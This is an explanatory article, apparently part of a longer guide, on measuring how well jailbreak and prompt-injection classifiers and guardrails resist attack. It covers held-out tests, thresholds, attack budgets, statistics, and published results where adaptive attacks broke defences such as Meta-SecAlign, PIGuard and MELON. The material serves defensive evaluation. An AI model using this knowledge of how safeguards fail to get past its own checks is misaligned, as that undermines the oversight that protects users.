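OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. It used the weaker half of one set of attacks for training and the stronger half for testing, and it also held out several datasets and all coding tasks. GPT-5.6 resisted between 50% and 89% of attacks in these tests. The stronger half came from the same attacker as the training data, so it tests whether the model can resist harder versions of known attacks. The coding tasks are a more demanding test because this training included none. When GPT-Red made new attacks on GPT-5.6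 in scenarios from a 2025 public contest, it succeeded less than 4% of the time, but GPT-5.6 had already trained on GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the attacks that people had written for the contest. Those came from different attackers, but they were old and had been written to target other models.

A company that makes classifiers could try the same approach at far lower cost. It could train one attacker against its current filter, a few earlier versions and some filters from other developers, and reward it for beating whichever one it faces.

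### Every saved attacker against every saved defender

As with human red teams, a falling success rate can mean a better defender or a weaker attacker. A cross-play table separates the two by pitting each saved attacker against each saved defender. These figures are invented:

| | Classifier after round 1 | Classifier after round 2 | Classifier after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker from round 1 | 60% | 10% | 45% |
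| Attacker from round 2 | 50% | 55% | 10% |
| Attacker from round 3 | 30% | 40% | 35% |

The attacker from round 1 succeeds against the last classifier 45% of the time, up from 10% against the previous one. Retraining has reopened an old weakness, as in the cycles that game theory predicts. A team that tested each classifier only against the attacker from the same round would miss this, because it would see attack success rates fall from 60% to 55% to 35%. OpenAI tested saved versions of its attacker and defender from different rounds against each other. Later attackers did better against nearly every version of the defender, so they had not lost the ability to beat the early ones.

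The table's results depend on whether the old attackers write new attacks or only supply their old ones. *RvB* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, January 2026) describes a system in which a red team rewrites harmful requests and a blue team adds written rules to a chatbot's guardrail, without training any model. In tests that replayed old texts, later guardrails blocked more of the attacks from every earlier round, and false positives stayed low. Against fresh attacks, the share blocked rose from 0% to 45% over four rounds, so more than half still worked at the end. The red team's average number of turns per success rose from 1.5 to 11.1. On JailbreakBench, a public collection that neither team had used, the final guardrail blocked 99% of attacks, but the first had already blocked 96%, so that test had little room to show an improvement.

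*FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, November 2026) uses the table to run the training itself. FORK is a guardrail that approves or rejects each action an AI agent proposes. The guardrail and its attacker learn by adding to written lists of lessons, while the underlying models stay fixed. Each entry in the table is the share of harmful goals that a saved attacker achieves against a saved guardrail in five attempts. The attacker can read the guardrail's messages and adapt between attempts. In each round, the program calculates which mixture of old and new attackers is hardest for the saved guardrails and draws the next opponents mainly from that mixture. The table records only attacks, so the researchers also score every version on harmless tasks.

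The table's figures are in-sample because the contests used the same 65 pairs of tasks that both sides were learning from. They can show that an old weakness has returned, but not how the guardrail will do on new tasks or against strategies the loop's own attackers failed to find. Man and colleagues therefore tested the finished guardrail in two other settings. On 677 scenarios with an attacker that adapted to every message, it cut the average attack success rate from 78.4% to 14.1%, compared with 55.0% for the best competing guardrail. On a benchmark with fixed attack texts and entirely new tasks and environments, attack success fell from 70.6% to 9.1%, and agents still completed 93.1% of harmless tasks. Both results are for the whole system, so they do not show how much of the gain came from using the table to choose opponents.

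## How should accuracy on new attacks be compared with accuracy on known ones?

A blue team that keeps some attacks out of training ends up with two scores. The known-new gap is the difference between them at the same threshold:

known-new gap = score on known attacks − score on held-out attacks

Suppose a retrained filter catches 90% of spam disguised with digits, an attack it trained on, and 50% of spam padded with innocent words, an attack it had not trained on. Padded spam may be harder to catch, so the 40-point gap doesn't by itself show that much of the filter's robustness failed to carry over.

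To find out, the blue team needs a comparison classifier. This should start from the same model and get the same amount of extra training data, but the data should contain no attacks. The figures below are invented:

| Filter | Digits (known) | Padding (held out) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained on digits | 90% | 50% | 40 points |
| Comparison filter, if padding is harder for both | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
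| Comparison filter, if the training helped only against digits | 60% | 50% | 10 points |

If padding is harder for both filters, the retrained filter leads by 30 points on each attack, so its advantage has carried over completely. If the training helped only against digits, the lead is 30 points on digits and zero on padding. The retrained filter's scores are the same in both cases, so the gap between its scores on the two attacks is not enough to tell the cases apart.

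### A worked example from 2019

Dinan and colleagues did not make this calculation, but their results on offensive messages allow it. Call the BERT classifier that they retrained on the first round of attacks A1, and the one that they retrained on the same number of ordinary offensive messages S1. Neither had trained on the third round. These are their F1 scores:

| Attacks | A1 | S1 | A1's lead |
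|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 (known to A1) | 71.8 | 51.7 | 20.1 |
| Round 3 (new to A1) | 32.1 | 12.3 | 19.8 |
| Gap | 39.7 | 39.4 | 0.3 |

A1 lost more than half of its score between the two rounds, but S1 lost almost exactly as much, so A1's lead barely changed. This suggests that the scores fell because the third round was harder for both classifiers, rather than because A1 failed to generalise. What A1 had learned from the first round still seems to have added about 20 points to its score.

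That conclusion depends on how one measures the lead. F1 also reflects false alarms, while recall counts only the share of offensive messages caught. Each round's test set had 100 offensive messages. A1 caught 70 in round 1 and 22 in round 3, while S1 caught 38 and 7.

| Measure of A1's lead | Round 1 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in F1 | 20.1 points | 19.8 points |
| Ratio of F1 scores | 1.4 | 2.6 |
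| Difference in recall | 32 points | 15 points |
| Reduction in missed messages | 52% | 16% |
| Ratio of the odds of catching a message | 3.8 | 3.7 |

The odds are the number of messages caught divided by the number missed, which is 70/30 for A1 in round 1. Depending on the row, A1's advantage stayed the same, nearly doubled or fell by more than half. Differences in recall are hard to compare because S1 was already close to the bottom of the scale in round 3. The odds partly adjust for this. But a website operator who wants to limit the number of insults reaching users would look at the missed messages, where the benefit shrank a great deal.

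A1 also flagged more harmless messages than S1. Its precision implies 25 false alarms among the 900 harmless test messages in round 1 and 15 in round 3, compared with 9 and 7 for S1. Part of A1's lead may therefore come from flagging messages of all kinds more often. If the scores of harmless and offensive messages follow bell curves of equal width, S1 would have caught about 54 offensive messages in round 1 and 12 in round 3 with its threshold lowered to give as many false alarms as A1. A1's lead in recall would then be about 16 percentage points on known attacks and 10 on new ones. These estimates are rough because they rest on so few false alarms.

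However, A1's lead of 19.8 points may be an underestimate because of how the workers collected round 3. Their messages had to fool A1's successor, which was trained on A1's training data plus round 2. A message that fools the successor will often fool A1 too, so the test was probably harder on A1 than on S1.

With only 100 messages per round, the estimates are imprecise. A1's lead in recall fell by 17 points, but the 95% confidence interval for that fall runs from about 1 to 33 points, assuming the four counts are independent. The results give good evidence that training on the first round helped against the third, but only weak evidence about how much of the benefit was lost.

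### Zeros by construction

Round 2 came straight after the round that A1 trained on, but it is not a fair test of A1, because workers could submit a message in round 2 only if it fooled A1. A1 was therefore bound to score 0. S1 scored 10.8, but the gap is not evidence that training on attacks made A1 worse. Ziegler and colleagues likewise shaded out each injury classifier's results on the attacks aimed at it, where the miss rate was 100% by definition.

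A model's score of zero on attacks selected because they fooled it partly reflects chance in its training. *Beat the AI* (2020) had crowdworkers write questions that a BERT model got wrong. The researchers then trained BERT ten more times on the same data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the examples. The new copies answered about 19% of the questions exactly right. If a blue team retrained its model on attacks and reported a rise from 0% to 19%, the gain would be no larger than retraining on the original data with a new random seed could produce.

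In the same study, BERT scored 37.4% on questions written to fool BERT after training on 10,000 others of the same kind, and 15.6% after training on 10,000 ordinary questions about the same passages. The benefit was about 22 points, not 37. On questions written to fool RoBERTa, which were new to both versions, the scores were 29.3% and 11.9%, a difference of about 17 points, so most of the benefit seems to have carried over. The comparison on known questions slightly favors the first version, because those questions were chosen for fooling a BERT trained, like the second version, on ordinary questions.

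When attacks are collected against a third model, the classifiers being compared don't automatically score zero, but the comparison can still be distorted. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four ordinary test sets by removing the examples that were easy for a chosen model, and repeated this with 18 different models as the filter. On one entailment dataset, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. The models' ranking also depended on which model was the filter, and those built on the same pretrained model as the filter lost the most accuracy. The remaining examples were disproportionately ones whose labels people disagreed about. A harder test therefore doesn't necessarily give a better measure of which classifier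 is more robust.

The safest approach is to collect the held-out attacks against a classifier that is equally similar to the two being compared, or against several classifiers. If that is impossible, researchers should at least report which classifiers the attacks had to fool.

### Several comparison classifiers

A single comparison classifier may be unusually good or bad. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, used 78 of them. Their subject was images, and their tests used unfamiliar photographs and video frames as well as attacks, but the method applies equally to text. They plotted each standard network's accuracy on the usual test against its accuracy on an unfamiliar one, and fitted a line. The line predicts how well an ordinary network with a given accuracy on the usual test should do on the unfamiliar one.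 Effective robustness is the distance above it:

ρ(f) = new(f) − β(known(f))

Here known(f) and new(f) are network f's accuracies on the usual and unfamiliar tests, and β is the accuracy the line predicts. The line fitted closely in most of the tests. Much of what earlier papers had called robustness was just higher accuracy overall.

The researchers fitted the line on a scale that stretches both ends. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) writes it as

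logit β(x) = w × logit(x) + b, where logit(x) = log [x / (1 − x)]

and w and b are the slope and intercept of the line. On this scale, an improvement from 90% to 95% counts for almost four times as much as one from 50% to 55%. The logit is the logarithm of the odds, so the last row of the table on A1's lead uses the same scale.

Dinan's study has too few classifiers to fit a line, but two of them can be usefully compared. S2, which had trained on two rounds of ordinary messages, scored 69.3 on the first round of attacks, close to A1's 71.8. On the third round, S2 scored 17.1, 15 points below A1's 32.1. A1 had trained on first-round attacks and S2 had not, so if A1 had merely memorised their peculiarities, its score should have fallen further than S2's, but it fell less.

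Effective robustness can also improve because the known score has fallen. Image networks trained on adversarial examples were 6.7 points above the line, on average, in a test that looks for the worst of several neighbouring video frames. But adversarially trained versions of one popular network, ResNet-50, were on average 8.5 points less accurate on that test than the version without such training. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in the new score itself:

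τ = new(after hardening) − new(before hardening)

Hardening is useful if both quantities are positive. A narrower gap between accuracy on known and new attacks does not help if the classifier misses more of the new attacks than it did before.

### One threshold, set on harmless text

A classifier that flags more texts of every kind will seem more robust. The table shows one invented classifier at four thresholds. Its scores for harmless texts, known attacks and held-out attacks follow three bell curves of equal width.

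| False positive rate | Known attacks caught | Held-out attacks caught | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 70% | 22% | 48 points |
| 1% | 90% | 50% | 40 points |
| 10% | 99% | 85% | 14 points |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

The gap is almost two thirds smaller in the third row than in the second, although the classifier has learned nothing. If a paper labelled the second row "before hardening" and the third "after hardening", the results would look excellent.

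Real detectors can give the same false impression. With thresholds Biswas had set on short prompts, ProtectAI v2 caught 35% of the documents containing scams or misinformation, and the smaller version of Prompt Guard 2 caught 10%. But ProtectAI v2 also flagged 39.7% of the harmless documents, a higher rate than for the harmful ones, while the smaller Prompt Guard 2 flagged 2.7%.

To compare two classifiers fairly, the blue team should set a separate threshold for each, so that both flag the same share of the same harmless development texts. A shared threshold such as 0.5 would not work, because different classifiers can flag different shares of harmless texts at the same score. The team should then keep each threshold fixed when testing on known attacks, held-out attacks, and harmless texts in the same format as the held-out attacks. The results on those harmless texts will show whether the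 two false positive rates now differ.

Matched false positive rates are better than companies' default thresholds for comparing how well classifiers separate attacks from harmless text. Default thresholds show what a customer would get. Fomin compared probes with Prompt Guard 2 and LlamaGuard at matched rates, but ran ProtectAI v2 and another detector at their default settings.

Setting a low false positive rate takes a lot of harmless text. Biswas had 399 harmless prompts for setting a rate of 1%, so each threshold depended on about four of them. The true false positive rate on similar prompts could therefore easily be between 0.4% and 2.5%, and two classifiers with the same false positive rate on the 399 prompts may differ noticeably on 10,000 others.

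### The same budget

The attackers must also try equally hard in both tests. Most of the evidence on this point comes from studies of chatbots. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines an earlier paper that reported success rates of 89% for a new attack and 31% for GCG. The two percentages measured different things, because the new attack generated 392 answers to each harmful request and submitted the most promising one for judgement, while GCG got one answer. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 answers will include at least one harmful one 98% of the time.

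In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show that the budget can reverse a ranking. They tested two attacks on the chatbot Vicuna, one that repeatedly rewords a request and one based on a fictional story. The rewording attack led by 32 points when it could collect up to 25 answers and the story attack got one, but trailed by 50 points when each could collect up to five. The researchers also changed the number of separate searches the rewording attack could run, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

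An automated attack's budget might be the number of texts it is allowed to submit to the classifier for scoring, or an amount of computing, as Howe and colleagues use. For human attackers, the budget is usually working time. Ziegler and colleagues gave contractors about the same amount of time to attack each classifier, instead of collecting the same number of attacks on each. They reasoned that with equal numbers of attacks, the result might depend on which contractors were good at attacking which classifier.

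The choice of starting texts also affects the comparison. Leaving out texts that were misclassified before the attack is sensible when testing only one classifier. But when two classifiers get different texts right, their attack success rates are calculated on different texts, and the weaker classifier may be tested on easier ones. It is better to compare them by attacking only the texts that both classify correctly, or by reporting the miss rate over all the harmful texts.

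### The same labels and severity

Label errors can create a gap by themselves. Suppose that a filter misses 10% of truly harmful texts in both sets and lets through 98% of harmless ones. If every label in the known set is right, but a rewriting program has made 20% of the held-out texts harmless, the measured miss rate on held-out attacks is

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 98% = 27.6%

Wrong labels account for the entire apparent gap of almost 18 points. Testing a comparison classifier on the same labels helps, but the wrong labels still shrink the measured difference between the two classifiers.

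Chouldechova and colleagues give a similar formula for chatbot studies, where a judge, often another language model, decides whether an attack has succeeded:

measured success rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, attacks on two chatbots succeed equally often, at 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time about each. Yet the measured rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes about the two chatbots. Checking a judge's overall accuracy is therefore not enough. The same applies to people or programs that check labels for a classifier, whose errors should be measured separately on known and held-out attacks.

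The errors can be very large. Nguyen and colleagues measured an attack that translates requests into less common languages. It succeeded 96.0% of the time when they counted every answer without a refusal phrase, but 2.7% of the time when a language model assessed whether the answer was harmful. Of the 50 answers they reviewed from one chatbot, 31 just translated the request back into English.

Known and held-out attacks can also differ in severity. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of blatant insults and 60% of mild ones, whatever the attack method. If 80% of the known attacks are blatant but only 20% of the held-out ones are, it will catch 88% of the first set and 67% of the second. The 21-point gap comes entirely from the difference in severity, not from the novelty of the attack method. To detect this, the blue team should have someone rate each text's severity without knowing which set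 it came from, then compare scores within each severity level.

### The average attack and the worst one

When a filter is tested on several held-out attacks, researchers have to decide how to combine the results. Suppose that a filter misses 2% of 900 texts from one method and 40% of 100 texts from another. Pooling the texts gives a miss rate of 5.8%, averaging the two methods gives 21%, and the worst method gives 40%. The pooled figure depends on how many texts the researchers collected by each method. The average of the methods is more stable, but an attacker who knows about the second method will use it, so the 40% figure better describes the filter's miss rate against that attacker.

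Pooling affected Fomin's results too. Fomin notes that the overall 8.4-point fall in AUC understates the problem on the datasets that matter most. The probe did well on several collections of harmless prompts whether or not it had trained on them, which shrank the overall gap.

The worst score across several attack methods tends to make a filter look weaker than it is. Suppose a filter misses exactly 10% of attacks from each of ten methods, and researchers test 100 texts per method. The worst measured miss rate will average about 15% by chance alone, and adding more methods will push it higher. Researchers can avoid this bias by using half of the texts to identify the worst method and the other half to measure its miss rate. They should also report how many methods they tried, since the worst of two is not comparable to the worst of twenty.

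A third option is to count a harmful message as missed if any of the methods gets it through. This models an attacker who can try every method, and the resulting miss rate can be much higher than the miss rate for the most successful single method. If two methods each succeed on 20% of messages, an attacker with both will succeed on 20% to 40%, depending on how much the two sets overlap.

### Success within k tries

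Spammers and people attacking chatbots rarely stop after one failure. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

P(at least one success in k tries) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, an attack with a 1% chance of success per try has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 tries. Small differences in the per-try rate are therefore important, though halving it to 0.5% still leaves about a 36% chance over 90 tries.

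The formula assumes that the tries are independent and equally likely to succeed. A chatbot may answer the same request differently each time, but most classifiers always give the same text the same score, so a new try requires a new text. If the attacker only slightly changes a blocked text, the classifier will probably block the new version too, and the formula will overestimate the attacker's chances. It can also underestimate them if the attacker learns from each failure.

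Even if tries are independent, using the average p overestimates how many messages get through when some are easier to disguise than others. Suppose p averages 10%. If every message has a 10% chance on each try, about 65% will get through within ten tries. If one message in ten always gets through and the others never do, the figure stays at 10% however many tries the attacker makes. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes this effect for mathematics problems and harmful requests. For any single item, the chance that every try fails shrinks exponentially with the number of tries, but the average over items often shrinks much more slowly because a few items have very low chances of success. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) accounts for this variation by fitting a Beta distribution, a flexible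 curve for quantities between 0 and 1, to the success rates of different requests.

A simpler approach is to make n tries on each message and count the successes, c. The estimate for k tries, where k is no larger than n, is then

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tries from n. With 2 successes in 20 tries, the estimate for five tries is 44.7%. Averaging these estimates over messages allows for easy and hard ones without assuming a curve. The tries on any one message still have to be independent. *Cortex* (2026), a report on coding agents, uses this estimate and treats an attack that adapts over several steps as a single try with a fixed budget. Counting its steps as separate tries would break the assumption.

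### How much could be luck?

When two classifiers are tested on the same texts, only the texts on which they disagree can show which is better. In the third round of Dinan's study, A1 caught 22 messages and S1 caught 7. The number caught by both was not reported. If A1 caught all 7 of S1's messages, the classifiers disagreed on 15, and A1 was right on all of them. If there was no overlap, they disagreed on 29, and A1 was right on 22. A paired test gives the probability that a fair coin would produce a split at least this lopsided in either direction. That probability is 0.006% in the first case and 0.8% in the second, so chance is an unlikely explanation for A1's higher recall on these messages.

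The test result applies only to the two classifiers as trained. Training them again with different random starting values would change their scores, so a blue team that wants to draw conclusions about the training method should repeat the training several times. The 37.4% score in *Beat the AI* was an average over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 2.1 points.

A more serious problem arises when researchers want to draw conclusions about attacks they have not tried, because the relevant sample size is then the number of attack methods, not the number of texts. Suppose that a filter is tested on ten held-out methods, with 200 texts each, and misses 30% on average. Treating the 2,000 texts as independent gives a margin of error of about 2 points. But if the methods' miss rates have a standard deviation of 15 points, the margin of error for the average method is about 11 points.

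The bootstrap can account for this. It draws a new sample at random from the original one, with repetition allowed, recalculates the score, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times to see how much the score varies. The choice of what to draw matters. *Cortex* draws whole test cases instead of single attempts, and a blue team should draw whole attack methods. Biswas drew individual texts, which gave an interval of 53% to 77% for ProtectAI v2's miss rate on 60 attacks inside documents. Those attacks came from two categories, scams and misinformation, so the interval describes further attacks in those categories, and the miss rate on a third category could fall well outside it. With only three or four methods, even drawing whole methods is unreliable, and it is better to print each method's score.

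A perfect score also has a margin of error. If a filter really misses a share p of attacks, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper limit:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

A classifier that misses no attacks in 100 tests could still have a true miss rate of about 3%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that ruling out a 1% miss rate takes 299 tests without a miss, and traces the underlying result to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 such tests.

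It is even harder to show that a small miss rate has fallen. Kaur asks whether a test of 520 prompts could distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. A perfect score would occur about 59% of the time at the higher rate and 77% of the time at the lower one, so it is poor evidence that the rate has halved.

The limit of 3/n also assumes independent tests, and 300 rephrasings of one attack amount to far fewer than 300 independent tests of robustness to new attacks. If a filter resists all five held-out methods in a study, the exact formula with n = 5 gives an upper limit of 45% for the share of other methods that might work. Even that figure assumes the five are a random sample of everything attackers might try, and held-out methods are never sampled that way.

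### What to report

The table lists the information needed to interpret a score on held-out attacks. The right-hand column gives that information for A1 and S1, with round 1 as the known attack and round 3 as the new one.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| How the held-out attacks differ from the known ones | A later round of the same task |
| Classifiers that the held-out attacks had to fool | The original classifier and A1's successor |
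| Comparison classifier | S1, trained on the same number of ordinary offensive messages |
| Rule for setting the threshold | Best F1 on validation data |
| False positive rate, known and held-out tests | A1: 2.8% and 1.7%; S1: 1.0% and 0.8% |
| Attack budget | Two tries per point |
| Label errors and severity in each set | No separate figures |
| Attacks caught, known and held-out | A1: 70 and 22 out of 100; S1: 38 and 7 out of 100 |
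| Worst held-out method, and number of methods | One collection method, so no worst case |
| Success within k tries on the same message | Not measured |
| Uncertainty, and what it covers | Lead of 15 points on held-out attacks, with a paired p-value of at most 0.8%; covers similar messages, not other kinds of attack |

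## What does a held-out test say about an attacker who adapts?

Researchers usually choose held-out attacks without looking at how the final classifier behaves, but a real attacker chooses an attack after seeing what the classifier blocks. If a spam filter catches every message padded with innocent words, spammers will notice that nothing is getting through and try something else. The filter's score on padded spam then applies only to spammers who keep padding their messages.

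### Three ways to test a finished classifier

Tests differ in how much the testers settle in advance:

| Test | What is fixed in advance | Example for a spam filter |
|---|---|---|
| Static attack set | The attack texts | 1,000 padded messages that somebody collected last year |
| Known method, run again | The program that writes the texts | The same padding program, which now queries the new filter to choose its words |
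| Adaptive attack | Only the attacker's goal | People who know how the filter works and keep changing their approach until something gets through |

Even the second test involves some adapting, because the program reacts to the filter's answers. Machine-learning researchers, as He and colleagues point out, use "adaptive" for an attacker who knows about the defence, while security researchers use it for one who refines an attack by repeatedly interacting with the target. A rerun is adaptive only in the second sense, but a determined attacker will adapt in both.

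The first two tests can already give very different results. TextFooler's old texts rarely fooled the retrained film-review classifier, but a new run of the program usually did. He and colleagues ran two published search programs against three language models trained with their full method, and the programs succeeded on 0% to 10% of 40 tasks, which is a good result for the second kind of test. But the programs used their public instructions, with nothing specific to the defence, so it is still unclear how the models would do against an attacker who had read the paper.

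### Why the held-out score is an upper bound

An attacker with several methods needs only one of them to work, so a filter can't do better against all of them together than against any single one. If a filter catches 90% of padded spam, it will catch at most 90% of the messages from a spammer who can pad them and also try other methods. This limit is subject to sampling error, and it applies only if the messages and threshold are the same and the spammer thinks of padding. The test gives no lower limit, so the filter might catch 85% of that spammer's messages or 5%.

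A filter can do very well on a static test set without being hard to beat. Suppose each message has a million possible rewordings and the filter catches 99.9% of them. The filter will catch about 99.9% of a static set containing one random rewording of each message, but every message still has 1,000 rewordings that would get through. A spammer who tried rewordings at random would need about 1,000 attempts to find one. A spammer who could see the filter's scores would probably need far fewer, because each score shows whether the last change helped.

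### Twelve defences under attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences for chatbots and AI agents with attacks tuned to each one. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. For Meta-SecAlign, a language model trained to ignore injected instructions, the attack success rate rose from a reported 2% on the fixed attacks in AgentDojo to 96%.

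Three of the twelve defences change the prompt, three retrain the language model, and two rely on information that the attacker is not supposed to have. The other four are stand-alone detectors. ProtectAI v2, Prompt Guard 2 and PIGuard are small text classifiers, while Google has not published the design of its Model Armor. The table shows how an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro did with each detector:

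| Detector | Success of one fixed attack | Success of a search with up to 800 queries | Median queries before the first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

The fixed attack made one attempt and the search made hundreds, so part of the increase from the second column to the third comes from the extra attempts alone. The first row shows how large that part can be. A fairer comparison is how much each detector lowered the success rate in each column. PIGuard stopped all of the fixed attack's successes but only 29% of the search's. ProtectAI v2 stopped half of the fixed attack's successes and a tenth of the search's. The detectors therefore still helped against an adaptive attacker, though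 much less than the fixed-attack results suggested.

PIGuard kept some of its advantage, but the agent completed 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard and 74% without it. This gap suggests that PIGuard flagged a lot of harmless data. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the detectors would look as robust at an acceptable false positive rate.

With GPT-5 Mini as the agent, the fixed attack never succeeded, even with no detector, so every detector had a perfect score and the scores gave no basis for comparing them. The search succeeded 75% of the time without a detector and between 49% and 81% of the time with one.

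Attackers also did better when they knew how the defence worked. MELON, one of the two defences that rely on hidden information, runs the agent a second time with a different request and compares its behaviour in the two runs. Against an agent based on a Llama model, a search for attacks succeeded 76% of the time when it used no information about MELON and 95% when it used the details. Rerunning a known method would not have revealed this difference.

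Developers can also run adaptive tests that are too weak. Data Sentinel, the other defence of this kind, uses a language model to flag injections. Its developers tested it against adaptive attacks and reported that it missed almost nothing, but Nasr and colleagues later got past it in every case they tried.

The researchers also held a contest with $20,000 in prizes and compared its results with those of their automated search on 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one person succeeded on every combination, while the search succeeded on 69%. The comparison favours the people, since hundreds of them could attempt a combination that the search attacked only once. But the best individual who tried all 29 also did slightly better than the search, succeeding on 75%. The search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, but people succeeded where it failed, so a plateau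 in an automated attack does not show that no attacks remain. The researchers conclude that a test can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

### Some defences held

*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) reports results for static and adaptive attacks on the same five models. These are language models that reason before they answer, not classifiers. Both of the paper's methods train a model to treat a disguised request like the plain one. Output training teaches the model to give the response it would have given to the plain request. Activation training pushes the numbers inside the network just before the response begins towards the values the plain request produces.

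For the adaptive test, the researchers trained a separate attacker against each model by reinforcement learning. Each cell gives the success rate of fixed attacks, followed by that of the trained attacker:

| Model | Injections, activation training | Injections, output training | Jailbreaks, activation training | Jailbreaks, output training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.2% → 63% | 1.0% → 81% | 2.4% → 14% | 51.0% → 36% |
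| Qwen3-8B | 0.7% → 59% | 2.5% → 94% | 0% → 0% | 18.4% → 30% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 34.2% → 50% | 17.8% → 43% | 1.0% → 0% | 0% → 15% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 39.3% → 37% | 27.6% → 57% | 4.5% → 1% | 0% → 1% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 2.0% → 96% | 3.1% → 98% | 11.2% → 33% | 14.3% → 57% |

For injections, the first number in each cell is the average success rate over single attempts, while the second counts a success if any of eight attempts worked. The extra attempts alone cannot explain the largest increases. If each attempt independently had a 0.7% chance of success, at least one of eight would succeed 5.5% of the time, far below the 59% for Qwen3-8B.

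A blue team that chose its training method by testing on fixed attacks could have picked the weaker defense against an attacker who adapts. On GPT-OSS-20B, output training did better against fixed injections (27.6% compared with 39.3%) but worse against the trained attacker (57% compared with 37%).

Activation training did hold against jailbreaks on three of the models, where the trained attacker succeeded on at most one request in 100. Attackers trained in the same way succeeded on at least 94% of requests against the undefended versions of these models. The attack was still limited, because the attacker was a model with 7 billion parameters that had 40 attempts per request, had no access to gradients, and had trained on only 15 of the 100 requests. Against the output-trained version of Phi-4-reasoning, it succeeded on 67% of those 15 but only 6% of the others, which suggests that an attacker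 who cares about one particular request should train on it. Against the activation-trained version, it succeeded on no requests in either group.

On Qwen3-1.7B with output training, the trained attacker had a lower success rate than the fixed attacks (36% compared with 51%). A real attacker could have used the fixed attacks instead. When an adaptive test gives a lower success rate than a static one, the adaptive attacker has missed attacks that work, and the higher rate is the better guide to the risk.

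### Classifiers trained from written rules

Anthropic has paid outsiders to attack the classifiers that guard its chatbot, Claude. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first of these systems, in which one classifier checks the user's request and another checks the answer as Claude writes it. The training data start from a "constitution", a list of rules about what to block and allow. The chemistry rules, for example, allow explanations of high-school chemistry and forbid help with obtaining restricted chemicals. A language model writes requests and answers for each category, and the researchers add variety with translations, paraphrases and known jailbreak techniques. If a new danger appears, the blue team can edit the rules and generate new data without waiting for a red team to collect examples.

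For the main test, Anthropic invited 405 people and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that gets past the safeguards on nearly every question in a field. They received a description of the system and ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), and submitted 113 reports. No participant got answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives, though nine did so for more than six. Some of the best reports exploited the marking scheme, for instance with very long answers, so they may overstate how much dangerous help the attackers got.

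These classifiers refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, which made them much too strict for ordinary use. Sharma and colleagues later built a more practical version for chemical weapons. It raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the chatbot by 23.7%. It blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from its training data, compared with 14% for the chatbot alone.

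However, no red team had targeted the practical version. The thousands of hours of human attacks tested a different classifier from the one with the low refusal rate. The researchers also set the thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible in their own jailbreak collection, within limits on false positives, so that collection was partly a development set.

Further testing found attacks that a classifier could miss if it evaluated the answer without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes the changes that followed. An "exchange classifier" processes the question and answer together. This takes more compute, so the next version screens everything with a smaller model and sends only about 10% of traffic to the larger one. The last version replaces the smaller model with a probe, which uses Claude's own activations and adds almost no compute, and combines the probe's score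 with the larger classifier's on suspicious exchanges.

Anthropic's red-teamers attacked all four systems. An attack counts here as a serious failure if it obtained sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions, and as a universal jailbreak if it obtained them for all eight.

| System | Attempts | Serious failures | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty programme | Refusals in real traffic | Relative computing cost |
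|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

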